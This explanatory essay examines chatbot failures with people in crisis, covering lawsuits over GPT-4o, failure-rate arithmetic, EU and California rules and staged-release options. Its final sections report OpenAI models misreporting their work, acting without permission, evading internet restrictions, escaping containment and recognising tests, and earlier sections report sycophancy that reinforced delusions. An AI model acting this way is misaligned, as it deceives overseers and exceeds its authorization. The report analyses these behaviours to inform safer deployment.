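This was a broad regression, meaning that the model's usual behavior got worse. A developer should be able to find such a change easily, without importance sampling or extreme-value forecasts. If an update made just 5% of ordinary replies too flattering, a random sample of 200 replies would contain at least one of them more than 99.99% of the time, and ten on average.

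A lack of test conversations is therefore unlikely to explain why OpenAI missed the problem. More likely, the tests didn't measure flattery well, or the people who decided on the release didn't treat it as a reason to wait. Developers also can't rely on users to report flattery, because people often approve of conversations that mislead them, as Sharma and colleagues found with Claude.

The plaintiffs' complaints about GPT-4o cover much more than the problem OpenAI acknowledged with its April update. Alice Carrier died about two months after that acknowledgment, so the April update alone probably can't explain the replies she received on her last night. Her mother also blames other updates between April and July 2025, and OpenAI's original design of GPT-4o.

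### Chance or design

Most plaintiffs allege causes other than chance, though random sampling can also produce a bad reply. The lawyers who asked for the cases to be coordinated blame design choices such as a memory that stores intimate details, a humanlike manner, sycophancy and features that keep the conversation going. Florida alleges that OpenAI cut GPT-4o's safety evaluation to one week so that it could launch ahead of Google.

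The number of bad replies a person received can help show whether they were due to chance. Suppose a model responds well to 99% of messages that express suicidal thoughts, and each reply is independent. A person who sends 41 such messages has about a 34% chance of receiving at least one bad reply, so a single failure would be unsurprising. The chance of ten or more is less than one in 100 billion. If Alice Carrier's full history contained that many, bad luck would be a very poor explanation. There would have to be a lasting cause, such as a weakness in the model or the influence of its own earlier replies.

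The timing of a failure can also hint at its cause. Sam Nelson's parents sued OpenAI in May 2026 over his death from an accidental overdose. According to CNA's *OpenAI faces lawsuit in California court claiming chatbot gave advice*, they say ChatGPT at first refused to advise him on drug use and warned him of the risks, but began to give such advice after OpenAI launched GPT-4o in 2024. A lasting change that coincides with a new model suggests a fault in that model. However, Nelson may also have changed how he asked, and ChatGPT had allegedly saved details of his drug use, which could have influenced its later replies. These explanations are hard to separate with only one user.

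Replaying the conversation would better show whether the bad reply was an unlucky draw or a repeatable fault. OpenAI could restore the same model, system prompt and saved memories, enter the conversation up to the bad reply, and generate the next reply 10,000 times. If five of those replies were bad, the original was probably an unlucky draw, but if 6,000 were bad, the model had a repeatable fault in that situation. Researchers could repeat the test from an earlier point in the conversation to find where it first went wrong. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, so a replay depends on whether the company has kept the model and the settings from that time.

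On the allegations alone, Lines's case looks most like a design fault, because ChatGPT allegedly supported the same delusion for weeks. Nelson's case also looks like one, because of the timing. The Raines describe something close to the weakness in long conversations that OpenAI has acknowledged, and that weakness is also repeatable. Carrier's case may be a mixture of chance and a design fault, since chance could explain one bad reply on the last night but not why OpenAI never alerted anyone.

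A design fault can still cause failures that are rare across all users. Suppose a model's tendency to agree with people does serious harm only during a manic or psychotic episode. If the model reinforced the delusions of one in 100 of the estimated 560,000 weekly ChatGPT users with possible signs of psychosis or mania, the problem would affect about 5,600 people a week, but only seven in every million users. Averaged over all users, it would look like a tail event, even though every case would have the same cause and a developer could fix it.

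Courts have not settled how product liability law applies to chatbots. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) notes that this law covers products, not services, and that OpenAI has called ChatGPT a "software based service" in its filings. In an earlier case against Character.AI, a court treated the chatbot as a product because the claims concerned specific design features. Randomness may be a weak defense for OpenAI in California. Nelson's parents cite a state law that bars AI companies from claiming in their defense that a chatbot caused the harm autonomously, and they argue that the law applies even if the product is "stochastic," meaning partly random.

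### What cases can't show

Lawsuits don't provide a failure rate, because nobody knows how many similar failures never reached a court. The 18 suits that Carrier's lawyers counted in June would represent 1,800 serious failures if one in 100 leads to a lawsuit, and 180,000 if one in 10,000 does. Both shares are guesses. A rise in the number of suits could mean that ChatGPT was getting worse, but also that more people were using it, or that families had learned from the news that they could sue.

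The cases that reach court are not a random sample. A family has to find the conversations, connect them to the harm and persuade a lawyer to take the case. Someone ChatGPT persuaded to call a friend has no reason to sue. Lawyers also choose which exchanges to put in a complaint. The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, cautions that the request for coordination is a partisan presentation. OpenAI can also choose what to quote in its court filings, so the same caution applies to them. A court would need the full record to know how many of Alice Carrier's 41 messages drew a bad reply.

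A person's use of ChatGPT before their death does not show that ChatGPT caused it. Among 800 million weekly users, an illustrative suicide rate of 10 per 100,000 a year would mean about 80,000 suicides annually even if ChatGPT had no effect. Many of these people would have used it in their last weeks, and some would have told it how they felt.

Conversations are better evidence than the mere fact that someone used a chatbot, because they show whether a reply discouraged the person from seeking help or supported a plan. But a court still has to decide what would have happened with a better reply. Either side can cite a previous illness. Alice Carrier had been diagnosed with borderline personality disorder, and a defendant could argue that such an illness might have led to the same outcome anyway. Her mother argues that the disorder made Alice more susceptible to ChatGPT's design, and that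 OpenAI knew people with mental illness might form unhealthy attachments.

Sometimes even the event behind a lawsuit is in doubt. In one of the suits filed on October 14, James Gates alleges that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to kill him. Prosecutors charged her with attempted murder in 2025 but dropped the case in April 2026 for lack of evidence.

Many of the cases involve models that OpenAI has since replaced. The conversations in Lines's case were with GPT-4o, and OpenAI says the versions that Alice Carrier and Sam Nelson used are no longer available. Newer models have scored much better on difficult conversations, so these cases probably overstate the risk from the current ChatGPT. But this may not be true of every case. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) describes conversations that became troubling in January 2026 and a death in late April,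 more than two months after OpenAI retired GPT-4o. His parents say that he had no history of mental health problems, that he raised suicide directly with ChatGPT on March 30, and that it alerted nobody in the 23 days before he died.

Despite these limits, one well-documented case is enough to disprove a claim that a safeguard always works. If a company said its chatbot recommends help whenever a user mentions suicide, a single authentic conversation in which it didn't would show the claim was false, whatever caused the user's later actions. The same conversation would hardly affect a claim that the chatbot recommends help 99.9% of the time, because that claim allows for one failure in every 1,000 conversations of this kind.

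A company's public statements therefore matter in some of the lawsuits. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the main charge in the eight new state suits is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety. OpenAI usually says that it trains ChatGPT to guide people toward support, which is an aim, so one failure can't disprove it.

Researchers can also turn cases into tests, as Archiwaranguprok and colleagues did with their simulations. A developer with the original conversations could go further by having a new model reply many times at each point where the old one went wrong. That would show how often the new model makes the same mistake in the same situation, but the developer would still need data from everyday use to know how often the situation arises.

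## Deciding whether to deploy with known remaining risk

A developer that has estimated its model's failure rate still has to decide whether to release the model. The invented chat service fails in 1% of its 100,000 difficult conversations a day. Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens to the people in those 1,000 conversations and on what would have happened to them without the service.

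### What a failure rate leaves out

A model that fails less often can still do more harm. Suppose Model E fails 1,000 times a day, always by leaving out a crisis line's phone number, and Model F fails 50 times a day, always by encouraging a user's suicide plan. Model F fails one-twentieth as often, but it does more harm overall if each of its failures is more than 20 times as bad as one of Model E's.

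The people who bear the risk may also differ from those who benefit. If each of the service's 99.9 million ordinary conversations saves someone a minute, the service saves people about 190 years every day. There is no agreed way to weigh those minutes against the harm to one person in crisis whom the chatbot talks out of calling for help. A developer that only adds up benefits and harms across all users could therefore approve a release that leaves the most vulnerable group worse off.

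Consent only partly resolves this concern. Users accept terms of service, but few could know the failure rate, and someone in a manic episode would have trouble weighing it. The product may also endanger people who have never used it, as the lawsuit over the killing of Stein-Erik Soelberg's mother alleges.

Whether to deploy also depends on what people would do without the new model. If it would replace a model that fails in 2% of difficult conversations, every day of delay means 1,000 extra failures. If people would otherwise have talked to a good friend, deploying a model with even a 1% failure rate might make things worse.

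Some harms are easier to notice and reverse than others. A developer can correct an outdated hotline number within hours of the first complaint. A user whose delusion the chatbot has supported for months may like the chatbot and never complain. If a failure contributes to a death, nobody can reverse it. At the same failure rate, a developer has more reason to hold back a model when the harm is permanent or hard to notice.

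### Legal standards for remaining risk

*Article 9* of the EU's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires the provider of a high-risk system to take measures that leave a residual risk "judged to be acceptable," both for each hazard and overall. The provider should first remove or reduce risks through design, as far as technically feasible, then add controls for the risks it can't eliminate, and give the companies that deploy the system the information they need. The article covers only risks that design, development or technical information can reasonably reduce, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, which reproduces the Act.

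Article 9 also requires providers to test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they define in advance, and to consider whether the system is likely to harm minors. But it doesn't specify what the thresholds should be. It applies only to high-risk systems, such as those for hiring or grading students, so it doesn't automatically cover a general chatbot. The EU has deferred these duties to December 2027.

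*Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, written while lawmakers were still negotiating the Act, called the European Commission's original approach to acceptable risk unworkable. It recommended that providers weigh costs and benefits and consider what is reasonable, with more guidance from regulators and more involvement of the people affected. The final Act no longer requires providers to reduce risks as far as possible by whatever means, but they must still work out what "acceptable" means.

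The Act places separate obligations on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, which it treats as posing systemic risk. A voluntary code of practice, described by artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives these developers one way to comply. Signatories commit to setting criteria for acceptable risk and using them to decide whether to proceed. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, notes that developers choose the acceptable level themselves but must define measurable risk tiers beforehand, so that they can't relax their standards just before a release. Two signatories could therefore set very different limits and both comply. The code mainly addresses large-scale dangers such as biological weapons, so it may not cover a chatbot's failures with individual people in crisis.

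In the United States, many courts judge a product's design by the risk-utility test, which weighs its dangers against its benefits. California's version comes from a 1978 case, *Barker v. Lull Engineering*. If an injured person shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. A jury can consider how serious and likely the danger was, whether a safer design was feasible, what that design would have cost, and how much less useful it would have made the product. A chatbot company could win despite known failures if every safer design would have made the product much worse. But courts apply the test only after someone has been hurt and has sued, and they have not settled whether a chatbot is a product.

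California also has a law on companion chatbots, SB 243, which took effect in January 2026. It covers systems that give humanlike responses and can meet a user's social needs over many interactions, but exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service. An operator may not let a companion chatbot talk to users without a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, which must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must also remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. Users injured by a violation can sue for damages of at least $1,000 per violation.

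From July 2027, operators must also report every year how many crisis referrals they made, but this number doesn't measure how often their chatbots failed. An operator that reports 10,000 referrals may have had 10,000 conversations that needed one and missed none, or 20,000 and missed half.

| Standard | Whom it binds | Test for remaining risk | Maximum failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 9 of the AI Act | Providers of high-risk systems, from December 2027 | The remaining risk is "acceptable" | None |
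| EU code of practice | Developers of the most advanced models that sign it | The developer's own criteria, set in advance | None, unless the developer sets one |
| Risk-utility test | Makers of products, when someone sues | Benefits outweigh risks | None |
| SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots in California | The operator maintains a protocol | None |

A legal limit on the failure rate would be hard to write well. If a law allowed one failure in 100,000 conversations, the invented service would comply even though it failed 1% of the people in crisis. Lawmakers would have to specify which conversations count, who grades them and how serious a failure must be, and update these rules as models and users change.

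### Comparing chatbots with human help

People who answer crisis lines also make mistakes. In *Comparing Models of Helper Behavior to Actual Practice in Telephone Crisis Intervention*, Mishara, Chagnon and colleagues (2007) silently monitored 2,611 calls to 14 crisis centers in a US network. Quality varied greatly between centers, and helpers did not systematically assess callers' suicide risk. The researchers concluded that the calls may have saved some lives, but that helpers occasionally responded unacceptably. In a companion paper on 1,431 crisis calls, they found that empathy, respect and solving problems with the caller were associated with better outcomes.

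These results are not directly comparable with a chatbot's failure rate. Someone who calls a crisis line has decided to ask a person for help, while a chatbot user may mention suicide halfway through a conversation about homework. The researchers rated whole calls for qualities such as empathy, whereas OpenAI's graders check individual responses against a company policy. The calls are also about two decades old, and crisis centers may have changed since then.

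Even if human helpers and chatbots failed equally often, their failures would be distributed differently. A caller who reaches a poor helper can call again and probably reach someone else. A fault in a widely used model affects everyone who writes to it in the same situation, and trying again may not help. But a developer can correct the fault for everyone at once, while a network of crisis centers has to retrain its helpers one by one.

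There is also evidence that chatbots help some people. Maples, Cerit and colleagues (2024), in *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots*, surveyed 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika. Thirty of them (about 3%) reported that Replika had halted their suicidal thoughts. These reports deserve to be taken seriously, but the survey had no comparison group, and people who had a bad experience may have stopped using Replika before the survey. Replika also did badly in the simulations by Liao and colleagues. Both findings can be true, because a product can help some people in crisis and harm others.

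A randomized trial gives stronger evidence about a different kind of product. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and colleagues (2025) assigned 210 adults to Therabot, a chatbot built for treatment, or to a waiting list. Depression symptoms fell by about half on average among Therabot users and by less among those on the waiting list. But the researchers supervised Therabot's replies, so a general assistant without such supervision might do worse. The trial also did not compare Therabot with a human therapist.

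To compare crisis lines with chatbots directly, clinicians would grade conversations from both using the same rubric, without knowing which were which. Researchers would also need to match the two groups of users and follow up with them afterwards, because a reply that a clinician rates highly may not keep the person safe.

### Releasing a model and improving it through use

One position is that developers should release a model once it seems reasonably safe, then correct the failures that appear. Some failures are too rare for any practical test to find, and replaying old conversations with a new model can't show how people will react to it. A developer that waited for certainty would never release anything, and its users would stay on the old model, which may be worse. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default in August 2025, OpenAI reported that the new model gave more than 25% fewer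 undesirable responses in mental health emergencies. By that measure, a delay would have left people in crisis with the less safe model.

The main objection is that the failures developers learn from harm people in crisis, while later users benefit. Use also doesn't improve a model unless the developer looks for failures, because complaints and ratings can miss many of them. New models aren't always safer either. For example, replies encouraging emotional dependence rose with GPT-5.4.

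The argument for early release is strongest when a new model replaces a clearly worse one for the same users and the developer measures failures in live traffic from the first day. It is weaker for a new product, such as a companion app for teenagers, because its users might not otherwise use a chatbot.

### Restricting use by vulnerable groups

Another position is that some people should not use chatbots for some purposes. Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that reviews media and technology for families, advises teenagers not to use Claude for mental health advice or emotional support. Testers for its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) used Claude's website and app between January and February 25, 2026, with accounts representing 13- to 17-year-olds. They used no methods more sophisticated than a typical teenager might try.

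The testers praised Claude's crisis response. When they signaled self-harm, Claude offered a crisis line to call or text from within the app, and it kept directing them to real help even when they pushed back. But it did not always stay cautious in a new conversation, and it did not check users' ages consistently. It sometimes warned against a dangerous behavior and then gave details that undermined the warning. It also asked follow-up questions in most exchanges, although Common Sense Media argues that a sensitive mental health conversation should quickly lead to human care. The organization rated the overall risk as moderate.

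The best argument for this advice is that teenagers have less experience judging confident answers, and that a chatbot lacks what a parent, friend or doctor knows about them. Simulations support it, because chatbots often missed indirect signs of suicide risk even when a system prompt identified the user as a teenager. The advice also doesn't require a precise failure rate, because even a small risk from the chatbot may be unnecessary if a teenager has a trusted adult to talk to.

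But not every teenager has such an adult, and some who avoid Claude may turn to a companion app that does much worse in tests. Formal limits are also hard to enforce. Anthropic already restricts Claude to adults, but the testers got in by giving false ages, and Claude did not block them even when there was substantial evidence that they were teenagers.

Software that estimates age would help, but it would make mistakes in both directions. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 users are minors, and the software identifies 90% of them but mistakes 5% of adults for minors. It would restrict 90 minors and 45 adults, and miss 10 minors. A third of the restricted users would be adults, some of whom may be in crisis. If the restriction means a more cautious chatbot, it would do those adults little harm, but if it means no access, it could harm them a lot.

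### Ending conversations about self-harm

The stricter rule sought in the Carrier suit would make ChatGPT automatically end any conversation about self-harm. A chatbot can't give a harmful reply in a conversation that has ended, and the rule would stop long exchanges before safety training could weaken. Outsiders could also check compliance easily by seeing whether the conversation stopped.

On the invented service, a perfect version of this rule would reduce harmful answers from 1,000 a day to zero, but it would turn away 100,000 people a day. Of these, 99,000 would otherwise have received acceptable help. Let *h* be the average harm from a bad answer and *c* the average harm from being turned away, both compared with an acceptable conversation. Ending every conversation is better only if

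1,000 × *h* > 100,000 × *c*, or *h* > 100 × *c*

A bad answer would therefore have to be more than 100 times as harmful as being turned away. This could be true if most people who were turned away called a friend or a crisis line. *c* could even be negative, meaning that people are better off on average when the chatbot stops. But if many of those turned away felt rejected and told nobody else, *c* could be large. Nobody has measured *c*, and we can't work it out from the failure rate alone.

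A real classifier would make the trade-off worse. With the example classifier from earlier, which catches 90% of difficult conversations, the service would end 90,000 of them and 999,000 ordinary ones. If the classifier's errors were independent of the model's, 100 harmful answers would remain, and the service would end about 1,210 conversations for every harmful answer it prevented.

Someone who learns that the word "suicide" ends the conversation may also switch to a chatbot without the rule, or avoid the word next time, which would hide the danger from every other safeguard. Crisis lines would need more staff. If all 100,000 people called and talked for 20 minutes each, the calls would fill about 4,200 eight-hour shifts a day.

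A narrower rule might keep much of the benefit. Suppose the developer could identify 5,000 very long conversations a day in which the model fails 10% of the time. Ending them would prevent 500 of the 1,000 daily failures but turn away 5,000 people. For the rule to do more good than harm, a bad answer would only need to be more than ten times as harmful as being turned away. The chatbot could also refuse to discuss methods but continue the rest of the conversation, or keep talking with the person until a human takes over.

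### Options between full release and none

Developers can limit how many people a new model could harm before they know its failure rate in real use by first giving it a small share of conversations. Suppose a service gives a new model 1% of its conversations, including 1,000 difficult ones a day. If the developers expect the model to fail in 1% of the difficult conversations, they expect about ten failures a day. If it actually fails in 3%, there will be about 30 a day, compared with about 3,000 in a full release.

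The developer could decide in advance to withdraw the model if it counts more than 20 failures in a day. If failures are independent, a model that fails at the expected 1% would trigger a withdrawal only about once in 600 days, and a model that fails at 3% would trigger one on about 96% of days. But this assumes that the developer notices every failure. If its graders catch only half of them, the model that fails at 3% would trigger a withdrawal on only about 8% of days, so the developer would need a lower threshold or a longer trial. Harms that build up over months, such as emotional dependence, could still go unnoticed.

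In a staged release, the first users should also resemble the later ones. In November 2026, OpenAI released the version of GPT-6.2 for everyday chats to paying and business customers first, without giving a date for free users. Geekweek's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić* contrasts this with October, when OpenAI offered GPT-6 to all 1.2 billion ChatGPT users. The article gives no safety reason for the staged release. If free users are younger or more often in crisis than paying ones, results from the first stage could underestimate the failure rate in the next.

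A developer can also keep a model widely available but involve other people when a conversation becomes dangerous. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that OpenAI began rolling out on May 7, 2026. An adult user names another adult, who has a week to accept. If automated monitoring later detects a serious self-harm concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained reviewers then assess the case, which OpenAI aims to finish in under an hour. If they agree the concern is serious, the contact receives a short message with the general reason and a link to expert guidance, but no details from the chat. ChatGPT already had similar alerts for parents who had linked their account to a teenager's.

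Trusted Contact can help even when ChatGPT's replies are poor, because it alerts someone outside the conversation. However, it works only if the monitoring detects the danger. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its classifiers sometimes underestimated the severity of content they should have blocked. If the monitoring has a similar weakness, some dangerous conversations will never reach a reviewer. The feature also can't help anyone who hasn't enrolled, including people who have nobody they trust enough to name.

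Limiting alerts to people who enroll makes human review much more practical. If 1% of users enrolled and they were typical of all users, the example classifier would flag about 10,900 conversations a day for review. At two minutes each, reading them would take about 45 reviewers working eight-hour shifts. A service that checked everyone's conversations would need about 4,500 reviewers. It would also have to decide whether to contact someone against the user's wishes, and such contact might discourage people from mentioning suicide at all.

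Human escalation can also mean moving the user into a live conversation with a counselor. In August 2025, OpenAI said it was exploring a network of licensed professionals whom people could reach through ChatGPT before a crisis became acute. This would keep the benefit of an early warning without leaving the person alone. But it requires enough counselors, and a user who wanted to talk to a machine may refuse the handoff.

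Incident reports can show problems that the developer's own tests miss. To help estimate failure rates, they should include both the number of failures and the number of conversations in which a similar failure could have happened. It would also help to report near misses, such as each time a classifier stopped a harmful answer, since the same weakness in the model might later produce one that the classifier misses.

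Before each release, a developer could publish a forecast of the model's failure rate, perhaps from deployment simulation, and the rate at which it would withdraw the model. A month after release, it could publish the measured rate. Outsiders still couldn't read the conversations, but they would know whether the forecast was right and whether the developer had followed its own rule.

A withdrawal plan also has to work quickly. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes an OpenAI agent that got around its internet restrictions during training on September 20, 2026. Monitoring alerted the company after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about two and a half hours. If the invented service took that long to withdraw a fully released model that failed in 3% of difficult conversations, about 300 more people would receive a bad answer.

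### The release of GPT-6.1 Astra that OpenAI canceled

Developers seldom withhold a finished model, but in September 2026 OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, which relays a *Wall Street Journal* report, the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing demanding tasks without help. But it was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done, went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools when this might have been unsafe.

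Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and preventing it from giving up when a task gets hard. GPT-6.1 Astra had become less prone to giving up, which OpenAI calls laziness, but Jain said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorization and communicating with users (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

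These failures concern models that carry out tasks, not conversations with people in crisis, but the decision still shows how much the available alternative matters. Users could continue with GPT-6 Astra, which did better on the behaviors that worried OpenAI. Without the new model, they had less capability but still had a working product. The choice would have been harder if the old model had been less safe than the new one.

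Withholding a model from the public also doesn't remove all its risks. In Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*, Jain said that OpenAI wants its models to be safe inside the company too, but has "an extremely high bar" for those it ships to users. Yet two OpenAI models had broken into the platform Hugging Face in July after escaping containment. Deciding to use a model inside the company is therefore also a deployment decision if the model can act on its own.

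OpenAI withheld only that model and continued to release others. On October 26 it published a system card for GPT-6.1 Terra, a different model in the same series. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests of mental health conversations and of deceptive interactions with users. On November 17, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a lighter model, GPT-6.2 Sol. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had only recently resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access.

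According to the system card quoted in thezvi's commentary *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognizing tests. The commentary argues that similar scores may therefore hide a decline. This is plausible, but recognizing tests more often doesn't by itself show that the model behaved differently.

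OpenAI handled other remaining risks by restricting what the models would do. In early tests, the models were worse than GPT-6 Astra at resisting attempts to get around their rules, so the company changed when they refuse high-risk requests. It also tightened the default limits on cybersecurity help. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that this makes the models less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work.

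OpenAI has described its standard for honest reporting without giving a numerical threshold. GPT-6.1 Astra did not meet the standard and GPT-6.2 Astra apparently did, although both did worse than GPT-6 Astra on some measure of honest reporting. The problem may have been much smaller in GPT-6.2 Astra, or OpenAI may have accepted more of it in exchange for other improvements. If OpenAI had published a threshold before the tests, outsiders could have told which explanation was right. Infobae reports that OpenAI was still investigating the causes of the omissions when it released the models.
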